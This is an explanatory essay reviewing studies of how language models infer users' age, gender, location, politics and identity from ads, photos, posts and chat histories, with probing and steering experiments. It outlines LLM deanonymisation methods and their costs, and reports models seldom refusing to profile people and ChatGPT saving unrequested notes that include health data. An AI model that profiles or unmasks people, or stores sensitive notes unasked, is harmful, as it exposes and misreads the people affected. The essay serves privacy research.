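People have less control over which adverts they see than over what they write. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive categories such as political beliefs or sexual orientation. But its software still chooses who sees each advert, and those choices vary with personal attributes. A list of the adverts someone has seen could therefore be a proxy for attributes that advertisers can no longer select.

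Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles*, using 435,314 advert views from 891 Australian Facebook users between 2021 and 2023. The users had installed a browser plug-in that recorded their adverts and had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, described each advert, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and then combined the summaries into a profile.

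Chen and colleagues report that the model easily beat baselines drawn from national statistics. But their volunteers were nothing like the nation. One baseline always guessed that a user supported the Liberal–National Coalition, and it was right 3% of the time, because only 3% of the volunteers did. Labor had the support of 37%. The paper gives the make-up of the sample, which allows a fairer comparison:

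| Attribute | Gemini's accuracy | Always guessing the sample's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 64% |
| Age (seven bands) | 41% | 21% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% |
| Education | 44% | 42% |
| Party preference | 42% | 37% |
| Income bracket | 9% | about 16% |

Measured this way, the adverts revealed a fair amount about age and gender. The model's average error on age was less than one band. The adverts also carried some information about politics, since the model identified some supporters of parties other than Labor, which a constant guess can't do. But the paper's phrase "alarming accuracy" doesn't fit the results for education, party or income.

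People did no better than the models on most attributes. Six volunteers looked at the adverts from 100 browsing sessions and guessed gender correctly 74% of the time, about the same as GPT-5 at 76%. They guessed employment correctly 38% of the time, compared with 53% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Location from photographs

Photographs can reveal where someone is even after the owner has removed the location data from the file. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a test called DoxBench from 500 photographs they took in California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. They compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7% of the photographs within about 564 metres of the right spot, the distance at which California law starts to treat a location as precise. GPT-5 placed 17.4% within that distance,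 and the people placed 6.0%. The median error was between 4 and 5 kilometres for both models and 37 kilometres for the people. These medians overstate the models' advantage because they leave out the photographs for which the models gave no usable address (15% for Gemini and 22% for GPT-5), whereas the people answered almost every time. GPT-4o had a median error of only 400 metres, but it answered just 13% of the time. The photographs came from six urban areas in one state, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

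### From attributes to names

A few attributes are often enough to single a person out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth is unique for 87% of Americans. Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous text or account to a real identity, or to another account.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could identify users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, from their posts. They chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the model's answers. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked a model with web search to work out who the user was. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times,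 so 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They measured the share of true matches each method found (recall) while requiring 99% of the matches it reported to be correct (precision). A method adapted from a famous attack on Netflix's film ratings found 0.1% of the true matches, or about one person. Their own method, which uses language models at every stage, found 45.1%, or about 445 people.

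The older method is a weak baseline here because its designers built it for tables of ratings, not unstructured conversation. But even a simple search for similar profiles, based on summaries written by a language model, reached only 4.4%. Most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the top candidates.

Both experiments have a selection bias, which Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and they probably mention their employer or city more freely than people who are. Deleting the link afterwards doesn't make the rest of their writing more guarded. The recall figures are therefore probably too high for people who care about anonymity.

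The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on an average profile. Even if it does, precision could fall. Suppose the method identifies 450 of 1,000 users correctly and 5 wrongly, so its precision is 99%. If 1,000 more careful users reveal so little that it identifies only 45 correctly and still gets 5 wrong, precision drops to 90%. An attacker could compensate by accepting only the most certain matches, but would then identify fewer people.

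Lermen and colleagues also estimate from a separate test on Reddit users that a version of their method would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match. To achieve this, the method could wrongly identify a match for at most about one in a million users who don't have one. They tested about 5,000 such users, far too few to establish so low a rate.

Identification rates were lower for people who expected anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that their system got 9 right and 2 wrong, though nobody could confirm this. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, including those with creative and other workers. They found 43 matches that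 survived several rounds of checking, or 3.4%. This is far below 67%, although many of the interviews probably contained less identifying information than years of forum posts.

Wen and Li then built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, so they would know the right answers. The best systems identified 47% to 48% of the people. These people had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so the selection problem applies here too. Without web search, three models whose weights anyone can download still identified 15% to 28%, using only the interview and what they had learned in training.

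### Has cost changed more than ability?

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models threaten anonymity mainly by making investigation cheap. A skilled human investigator would also recognise the clues their system used. Pseudonymous users were safe because hardly anyone would spend hours investigating a stranger, and that protection disappears when a model can do the work for a few dollars. Staab and colleagues' cost comparison, $20 against $2,250, supports this argument.

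There is also some evidence that language models identify people better than older methods do. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents identified 79.2% of people in the sparsest version of the Netflix data, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. The strongest evidence is only days old and comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, in which Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates.

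The main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. (One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had ethical approval to study the reviews.) Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

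Probably no one could do this from memory for thousands of reviewers, so cost can't be the whole explanation. The models' reported confidence was also a useful guide to which answers to believe. On the public texts, when Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. Someone who acted only on those answers would make far fewer mistakes than the overall accuracy suggests. As in 2023, the models rarely refused.

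How accurately the models identified a writer depended heavily on how much of that person's writing they had probably seen in training. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, the names of various authors and asked how well it knew them. It then correctly attributed 92% of the stories by authors it had said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of the texts by people it had said it did not know at all. Conference reviewers have usually published papers, and the most active Reddit users have left thousands of sentences online. A model probably could not name a commuter who has posted only a few comments, even if it could tell that they live in Melbourne.

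## How often are these inferences wrong, and who is misread?

A model can be right about most people's sex without learning anything about any of them. If an online forum for plumbers has 90 men and 10 women, a program that labels every member "male" is right 90% of the time. This is the forum's majority-class baseline, and a language model that scored 90% there would have done no better than the program.

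Accuracy also conceals which people a model gets wrong. Suppose that a second program labels ten members as women, and that five of them are. It is wrong about five men and five women, so it too is right 90% of the time, but it has found half of the women and the first program found none. To bring out such differences, researchers often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

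For women, the second program has a precision of 0.5 (five of its ten guesses are right) and a recall of 0.5 (it finds five of the ten women), so its F1 is 0.5. The first program's F1 for women is 0. A weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size. Because men carry 90% of the weight, the weighted F1 is 0.90 for the second program and 0.85 for the first. A program can therefore get a seemingly good score by calling everyone a man, so weighted F1 needs a baseline as much as accuracy does.

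The same thing happens with real data. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) by 1,000 people who had answered a survey about themselves. In a side test, three models had to infer the author's attributes from a single post. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the right race for 79% of the posts it answered. Always guessing the most common answer would have done about as well, because 79% of the authors were white. Claude was right about 96% of the white authors, 22% of the Hispanic authors, 17% of the Black authors and almost none of the others. It beat the baseline of guessing the most common answer on gender (69% against 54%) and slightly on political ideology (35% against 31%). On the other six attributes, including age and income, it did no better than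 the baseline.

The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to guess for 76% to 99% of the posts, depending on the attribute, while Claude answered for 75% to 99%. In the Reddit experiment by Staab and colleagues, OpenAI's models had refused nothing and Anthropic's had refused a little. So a provider's refusal rate in one test doesn't reliably predict its rate in another. A refusal also doesn't show that the model couldn't have guessed correctly.

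### A thousand ChatGPT histories

The fullest evidence on who gets misread comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They recruited ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The users donated their complete chat histories and reported their age bracket, gender and country of residence.

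The donors had written 1.24 million messages, and 34.5% of these contained personal information. The typical donor revealed some within the first 14% of their history. They wrote mostly about work, studies, habits and moods. Of the messages with personal information, only 1.5% were mainly about the donor's age and 0.3% about their gender.

Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, to find and remove messages in which users described themselves explicitly ("As a single mother..."). They also dropped users with very few messages, which left 1,057 people. Then they gave the remaining messages to the same model and asked it to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. The weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The baseline of always answering "India", "male" and "25–34" would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and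 0.23. The model correctly inferred 81% of countries (baseline 43%), 76% of genders (66%) and 52% of age brackets (40%).

So the model did extract information about all three, but how much depended on who the user was:

| Group | Users | Share the model identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
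| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, but only 56 of the 697 men (8%) as women. The paper's summary gives the first figure as half. The model gave no usable answer for another 14 women, and it did not identify anyone aged 45 or over.

An earlier version of the paper reported much higher scores, including 0.84 for age and 0.90 for gender. In that version, the model read longer and longer portions of each person's history, up to 20 portions per person, and the researchers stopped at the first correct answer and counted it. With only four age brackets, a model that keeps changing its answer will often give the right one at some point. The current figures come from one answer per person, based on the whole history.

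### Did the place names stay in?

The score for country is the highest of the three and the hardest to interpret. If the messages still contained place names, the model could sometimes have read the answer instead of inferring it.

The paper is inconsistent about whether software removed named entities, which include people, organisations and places. The introduction says it did. The methods section says the software only flagged them, and only in English messages, for the separate count of what users disclose. It says the filter for self-descriptions determined which messages the model received. That filter's instructions cover the user's own age, gender, family role, religion and background, with "As an Indian" as an example. They don't mention places, so a question about buses in Lagos would pass.

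Place names therefore probably stayed in, at least in the messages that weren't in English. The language was another strong clue, since hardly anyone in the other three countries would write to ChatGPT in Portuguese. The 0.86 is best read as measuring how easily someone could sort such a dataset by country after a filter like this one, not how much of that sorting required inference. But the place names can't have revealed everyone's country, because the model still got it wrong for 89 of the 190 Pakistanis.

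The results for gender and age depend much less on place names. If anything, gender should have been easier to infer than the scores suggest, because Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu often mark the speaker's gender in ordinary grammar (a Brazilian woman says thank you with *obrigada*, a man with *obrigado*), and the filter wasn't designed to catch those markers.

### Four stereotypes

The model wrote a short justification before each guess. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of these and found four recurring assumptions: technical subjects suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and an interest in current things suggests youth. When the model misidentified a woman as a man, it usually cited technical content, often with the phrase "male-dominated". It guessed that people over 45 who asked about 3D animation or job applications were 25 to 34. It also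 guessed that 98 people lived in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom, though everyone in the study lived in one of four other countries.

A model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it reached its answer, but these reasons fit the errors and the findings of other studies. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examined models' mistakes about the gender of speakers in parliamentary debates. Assertive or technical language led the models to guess "male", and personal or emotional language led them to guess "female". The models guessed "male" in 145 of the 176 mistakes on economic topics and "female" in all 33 mistakes on women's rights.

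Some of the pattern would appear even without stereotypes. Two-thirds of the ChatGPT donors were men. A model that maximized its accuracy given that proportion would label every unclear case "male", so all of its errors on unclear cases would be about women. Similarly, only 6% of the sample were 45 or over, so a model could ignore that age group and lose little accuracy.

But Llama had no information about the make-up of the sample, so that make-up can't explain its guesses of "United States". A better explanation is that the model applied proportions from one population to another. Much of the fluent English on the web comes from Americans, so "American" is a sensible guess about a random English web page but a bad one about a Nigerian accountant's ChatGPT history. These proportions come from the model's training, so a list of its inputs doesn't show which population they came from.

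### Chats compared with searches and videos

Of the Indian donors, 212 also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing, so Zaman and Garimella could compare four kinds of record about the same people. ChatGPT histories were the most revealing about age, with an F1 of 0.54, followed by YouTube searches (0.49), Google searches (0.44) and YouTube viewing (0.39). For gender, all four scored between 0.86 and 0.90, while always guessing "male" would have scored 0.74.

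This part of the study included only 38 women. The model identified about 23 of them from Google searches and 20 from ChatGPT, so three people account for most of that difference. YouTube searches were the best source for religion (F1 of 0.83), because people look up prayers and rituals by name. ChatGPT revealed more about education and voting, and Google searches more about income. The model did not identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four records.

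### Questions that should get no guess

Some text reveals so little about its writer that a model asked to describe them should sensibly answer "unknown". In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give that answer. They collected 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked 18 models to infer the asker's gender, race, income and education, and whether they lived in a town or the country. They counted any guess as a failure.

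GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. The models' guesses mostly described a white, well-off, educated man living in a city. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, guessed "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53. In the paper's example, the guess for the cruise question was "female", and the reason given was that women like to plan their holidays in advance.

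The instructions explain much of this. They listed two options for each attribute, did not mention "unknown", and told the model to choose the best ones. When Panda and colleagues allowed "unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though some about education remained. The main result therefore shows how readily models guess when asked, but doesn't show that they make the same guesses when nobody asks.

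Panda and colleagues looked for signs that the guesses affect ordinary answers. In the three models they examined, the answer to the plain question was slightly closer in meaning to the answer for a user of the guessed gender than to the answer for a user of the other gender. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the answer for a male user and 0.96 to the answer for a female user.

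DAIQ also can't measure how often the guesses are wrong, since nobody knows who would have asked these questions. Most people who ask the one about ethical hacking may well be men, in which case "male" would usually be right. Counting that guess as a failure reflects the reasonable view that a model should not assign someone a sex based on such odds, but it does not measure accuracy.

### Three answers about happiness

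*DAIQ* has many questions, but their writers are unknown. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* has only three writers, whose ages a college class had recorded. A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 each answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The boy's answer is formal and full of qualifications, while the 45-year-old's is mostly about ice-hockey tickets.

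Six models had to match the answers to the writers. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. Claude Fable 5 got 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5 did about the same as chance (35%), while GPT-4o (25%) and DeepSeek V4 (23%) scored below chance. DeepSeek attributed the boy's answer to an adult 90% of the time. It was also the most confident of the six, with an average stated confidence of 88%.

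The options helped the models a great deal. Without them, even Fable 5 estimated the boy's age to within three years only 26% of the time, and Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek never did. Accurate context could also mislead the models. Fable 5's accuracy on the matching task fell from 94% to 69% when the researcher told it that the answers came from a community-college biology exam.

Desai and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a useful guide to whether it had correctly identified who wrote a text, but for the inferences here, confidence was uninformative or misleading. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Only Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight.

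The study had 1,081 sessions but only three texts, so the large number of sessions doesn't make the sample of writers any larger. The texts were also deliberately chosen to be awkward, because the youngest person writes most formally, while in most writing formality may be a fair clue to age. The study didn't compare the models with human readers, who might also have taken the boy for an adult. The signed originals are lost, so no one can now check the ages against them. The experiment proves that several recent models can be confidently wrong in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they are.

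### Why did the Reddit scores look so much better?

GPT-4 was right 85.5% of the time on Reddit profiles in 2023, and newer models have done much worse in some of these tests. Text length explains part of the gap, since the Reddit profiles had about 11 comments each, while the posts in the recommender study averaged 92 characters. A single conversation also gives a model little evidence. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, 7,481 single chatbot conversations by people who had described themselves in a survey. It beat the baseline on only two of seven attributes, gender (59% against 50%) and proficiency in English (70% against 59%). For education it scored 33%, while always naming the most common level would have scored 60%. It too guessed "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often.

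Length can't be the whole explanation, because the donated ChatGPT histories were often far longer than the Reddit profiles. Extra text also did little to improve the model's guesses about gender, which were correct for 73% of donors after it read the first twentieth of their messages and 76% after it read all of them.

The difference in ground truth probably matters more. Staab and colleagues scored GPT-4 only where a human reader was fairly certain of the answer. A woman who wrote only about code would probably have had no label for sex, so calling her a man would not have counted as an error. Zaman and Garimella counted every donor, whatever the donor had written about. They also removed explicit self-descriptions, while the Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used still contained remarks that nearly stated the answer.

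This doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-4 identified the gender of 90% of Twitter users in a test that didn't depend on human readers' guesses. Llama may be worse at the task than GPT-4, or ChatGPT users in these four countries may be harder to classify than the Twitter users were. The comparison also depends on the attribute. For age, Staab and colleagues accepted a guess within five years of the label, but Llama's guess counted as an error if it put a 34-year-old in the 35–44 bracket. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

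The Reddit score is also closer to the risk for someone whose writing contains clues that a careful reader would notice, while the scores on donated histories are closer to the accuracy a company would get if it ran a model over all its users, including those who reveal little. The company's profiles would be moderately accurate across the whole group, with the errors concentrated among women and older people.

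### Exposure and misreading

Zaman and Garimella argue that correct and wrong inferences harm different people. Users who match the model's assumptions, such as young men in technical jobs, are exposed, because the model correctly infers things they may have chosen not to say. Women in the same jobs, older people with modern interests, and professionals in Nigeria or Pakistan who write fluent English are misread and have false facts attached to them. The study has no data on what advertisers or anyone else did with such guesses, so this is an argument about likely harm.

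A wrong inference can protect people. A woman who asks for help with Linux under a pseudonym may be glad if a stranger's model classifies her as a man. But she can't rely on this, since Llama identified half of the women correctly, and the same error can harm her elsewhere. If a health service used inferred sex to decide who sees its notices about breast screening, she would miss them. A chatbot that misclassifies a Nigerian as an American could give them tax advice for the wrong country.

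A wrong guess about some attributes is as dangerous as a right one. When GPT-3.5 guessed the sexual orientation of OkCupid users, most of the people it labelled gay or bisexual were probably straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, everyone on a list of people labelled this way would be at risk, and an official holding the list could not tell which labels were wrong.

More accurate models would misread fewer people but expose more of them. Abstaining when the evidence is weak reduces both problems, and the second prompt in *DAIQ* shows that a few words of instruction can make a model abstain. But whoever writes the prompt decides whether to include those words, and someone who wants to profile strangers has no reason to. Abstaining also doesn't protect people whose writing makes the answer obvious.

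Groups can fare differently even when a model makes no usable guess about anyone. In the main experiment by Pagan and colleagues, the models picked ten posts to recommend from each batch of 100, with no information about the authors. On average, the share of people aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the recommended authors than among the rest. One likely reason is that the models preferred posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of the posts by the oldest authors and 15% of those by the youngest. The models' choices changed little when the researchers added the authors' actual demographic details to posts that already showed likes and follower counts. An audit that tested only whether the models could state an author's age would have missed the difference between age groups.

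People a model misreads may also struggle to correct the mistake, because a copy of their data doesn't include any inference that wasn't saved.

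## Does a chatbot form a picture of its user without being asked?

GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne because researchers had asked it to guess. Suppose the commuter had instead asked for advice on staying calm at busy junctions. GPT-4 might have worked out the city anyway and used it in the reply, or it might have given tips that would suit a driver anywhere. Its success at the guessing task doesn't show which it would have done.

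Newspapers now publish prompts for readers who want to find out what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as those in The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026). A chatbot may form its estimate only when it receives such a prompt, so its answer shows what it can infer but not whether it had already done so. Researchers have looked for unrequested estimates in models' activations and in the notes that chatbots save.

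### How a linear probe works

A probe predicts an attribute from a model's activations, which the model produces in a stack of layers, with one series of numbers per token in each layer. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta, each series has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

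Here the x's are the activations, the θ's are the weights, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%.

To train a probe for gender, researchers take the language model's activations at one chosen token and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's probabilities match the users' known genders as closely as possible. They then test the probe on conversations not used in training. They keep the probe simple because they want to find out whether the model has already inferred the user's gender, and a powerful classifier could infer it even if the model had not.

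### A dashboard for a chatbot

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used linear probes to look inside Llama-2-Chat-13B for estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers had no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write 13,900 conversations in which an invented user had a given attribute.

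The researchers trained two sets of probes. For the first set, they added the beginning of a sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its last token. These probes identified the right group for 94% to 98% of the held-back conversations. But adding those words is close to asking the model for a guess, so this result doesn't show that the model had an estimate beforehand. The second set read the activations at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added, and was right for 91% to 96% of the conversations.

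The researchers also used the probes to change the model's answers, a technique called steering. A probe's weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's output. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations in ten of the model's layers while it generated an answer, without changing the text of the conversation. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering towards opposite groups, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups.

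With the second set of probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for all 30 questions on age, all 30 on education, 97% of those on socioeconomic status and 93% of those on gender. Guessing would have been right half the time. In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it towards "low socioeconomic status", it said there were no direct flights.

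Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings next to the chat, with buttons for overriding them. They tried it on 19 people, who asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have done better, at about 86%, because all 19 people had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which the dashboard treated as one age group. Over the whole conversation, the readings were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

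Eight participants were surprised that the readings existed or that they were so accurate. Five found them uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, most wanted to see the readings, and the average rating for this was 6.1 out of 7. One woman said that if the model was always going to have a picture of her, she would rather be able to see and adjust it.

The buttons let participants look for bias themselves, and nearly half found some. Three users got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Before he used the buttons, the dashboard had wrongly classified him as a woman, and the chatbot had suggested dresses. The researchers saw several cases like this, where the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched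 the chatbot's answers.

### Miso soup and clothing design

The models that wrote Chen and colleagues' conversations relied on stereotypes, so the invented users mostly revealed their attributes that way. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated stereotypes from explicit statements. They assembled 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Each simulated user either began with a fact about themselves, such as "I am a 16-year-old", or did not. The user then talked for six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of one group.

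The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" option. When users disclosed nothing, stereotyped topics often changed the readings. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma read "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. OLMo's readings changed less.

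The models' direct answers barely changed. When the simulated user asked questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user at a festival from the user's own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. So someone who asks a chatbot what it has inferred can get an answer that doesn't mention the inference, even when the inference affects other replies.

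An explicit statement from the user made the inference more accurate but did not always override stereotypes. When users stated their gender and then discussed topics associated with another gender, the probe for Llama identified the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Stereotypes affected Gemma more. When users said they were white and then mentioned interests stereotypical of another racial group, the inferred race usually matched the stereotype rather than the statement. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often than they did after neutral topics.

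Steering the models towards the group that the user had stated largely corrected this. When users had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" made the models' indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

Real users are less extreme than these simulated ones, who spent six rounds only on one group's stereotypes. The probes also gave odd readings on conversations unlike the introductions they were trained on. For example, the age readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" in neutral conversations.

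### Would counting words do as well?

Imagine that a role-played pensioner mentions her grandchildren and her hip replacement. A program that counts words could put her in the right age group without any model of the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how far this goes. Garg took the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released and trained a classifier only on which words, pairs of words and short runs of letters they contained. It did about as well as the probes:

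| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' probes, with the added sentence | Their probes, without it | Garg's wording-only classifier | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

The activations carry information about the words in the conversation, so a probe can pick up the same cues as a word counter. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model has used those words to estimate who the user is. Chen and colleagues argued that their probes detected more than word cues, because accuracy generally rose in the deeper layers. But information from earlier words takes several layers to reach the token where the probe reads it, so accuracy could rise with depth even if the probes detected only those cues.

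The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes these characters, so some of its cues weren't about the users. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

Garg doesn't conclude that the model has no picture of its user. The published accuracies can't settle whether it does, because the writers of the conversations were told to make the attribute show. A better test would use text whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Neplenbroek and colleagues come closer to this. A word counter trained on introductions like "I am Asian" wouldn't learn to connect miso soup with the label, so the connection most likely came from the language model. But their probes needed the added sentence, so the model may have made the connection only when that sentence prompted it.

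Steering provides a different kind of evidence, which Garg's result doesn't affect. It shifts the model's activations along a direction but leaves the words of the conversation unchanged, so a word counter would give the same reading before and after. If the answer changes, the shift must have caused it, so the model's answer depends on whatever the direction encodes.

Changing a model's answers by steering doesn't show that the model forms an accurate estimate of the user in ordinary use, or that it forms one at all. Strong steering can produce effects that no real message would. When Neplenbroek and colleagues kept increasing the strength, the answers eventually consisted only of the group's name. Finding a difference in answers that arises from a user's own words, and then removing it by steering, would be more convincing.

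### One emoji

*What gives you away* (2026), an online post, describes a small version of that test on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. Its author took 48 ordinary messages on subjects like travel, cooking and tech support, changed one feature at a time to make 520 pairs, and compared the probe readings within each pair.

Adding a single emoji shifted the gender prediction more than any other type of edit, including an explicit statement about the user. It flipped the prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Making the grammar more complex raised the education estimate by around 17%, while adding typos lowered the predicted level in 8% of cases. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. British spelling and expanded contractions ("I am" for "I'm")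 had almost no effect.

The pattern of effects was similar in three other models, with rank correlations of about 0.9. But part of that agreement may come from the probes, which the author modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. If the invented women in the training conversations used more emojis than the invented men, a probe would learn that association from any of the models.

The readings are also a poor guide to what the model infers about any one person. The probe gave a 94% probability that the user was male after a neutral message, and still about 50% after a message beginning "As a mum of three". A commenter suggested that this default might come from the probe rather than the model. The author then asked the model for the user's gender after neutral messages, and it answered "male" 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe. So the model does seem to lean towards "male",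 but the probe exaggerates it.

The steering test used a message asking how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji switched the gender reading from male to female, and the reply contained more about anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards "male", the extra reassurance disappeared. This is the right kind of test for whether an unprompted estimate affects an answer, but it is a single example, as the author acknowledges.

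### What ChatGPT writes down

Chatbot memory consists of notes about a user that a chatbot stores and reuses in later conversations. These notes last much longer than activations, which exist only while a model processes text, and users can read at least some of them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT memory of 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data under European law and donated them. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 entries about 65 of the users and none about the other 15. In conversations that produced any entries, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

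Users had asked for 4% of the entries, with words such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allows when the information might be useful later. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a larger but rougher count, in which 99.4% of 12,112 entries from 766 users were unrequested.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the entries. It labelled 28% as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7% as containing data from specially protected categories, most often about health. These figures are approximate, because its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time in a sample of 100 entries. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively.

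GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. Some of it is intimate, such as a note that a user has a fear of failure, particularly about career decisions. But the category is broad enough to include a note that someone had not known what a Gantt chart was. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire, which includes any preference or goal, and 14% recorded an emotion.

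### Notes or inferences?

Press coverage, such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), emphasised secrecy. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a similar article in *Futurism*. But according to the study's summary, 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what the user said, which seems to mean that ChatGPT mostly recorded users' statements rather than drawing conclusions from them.

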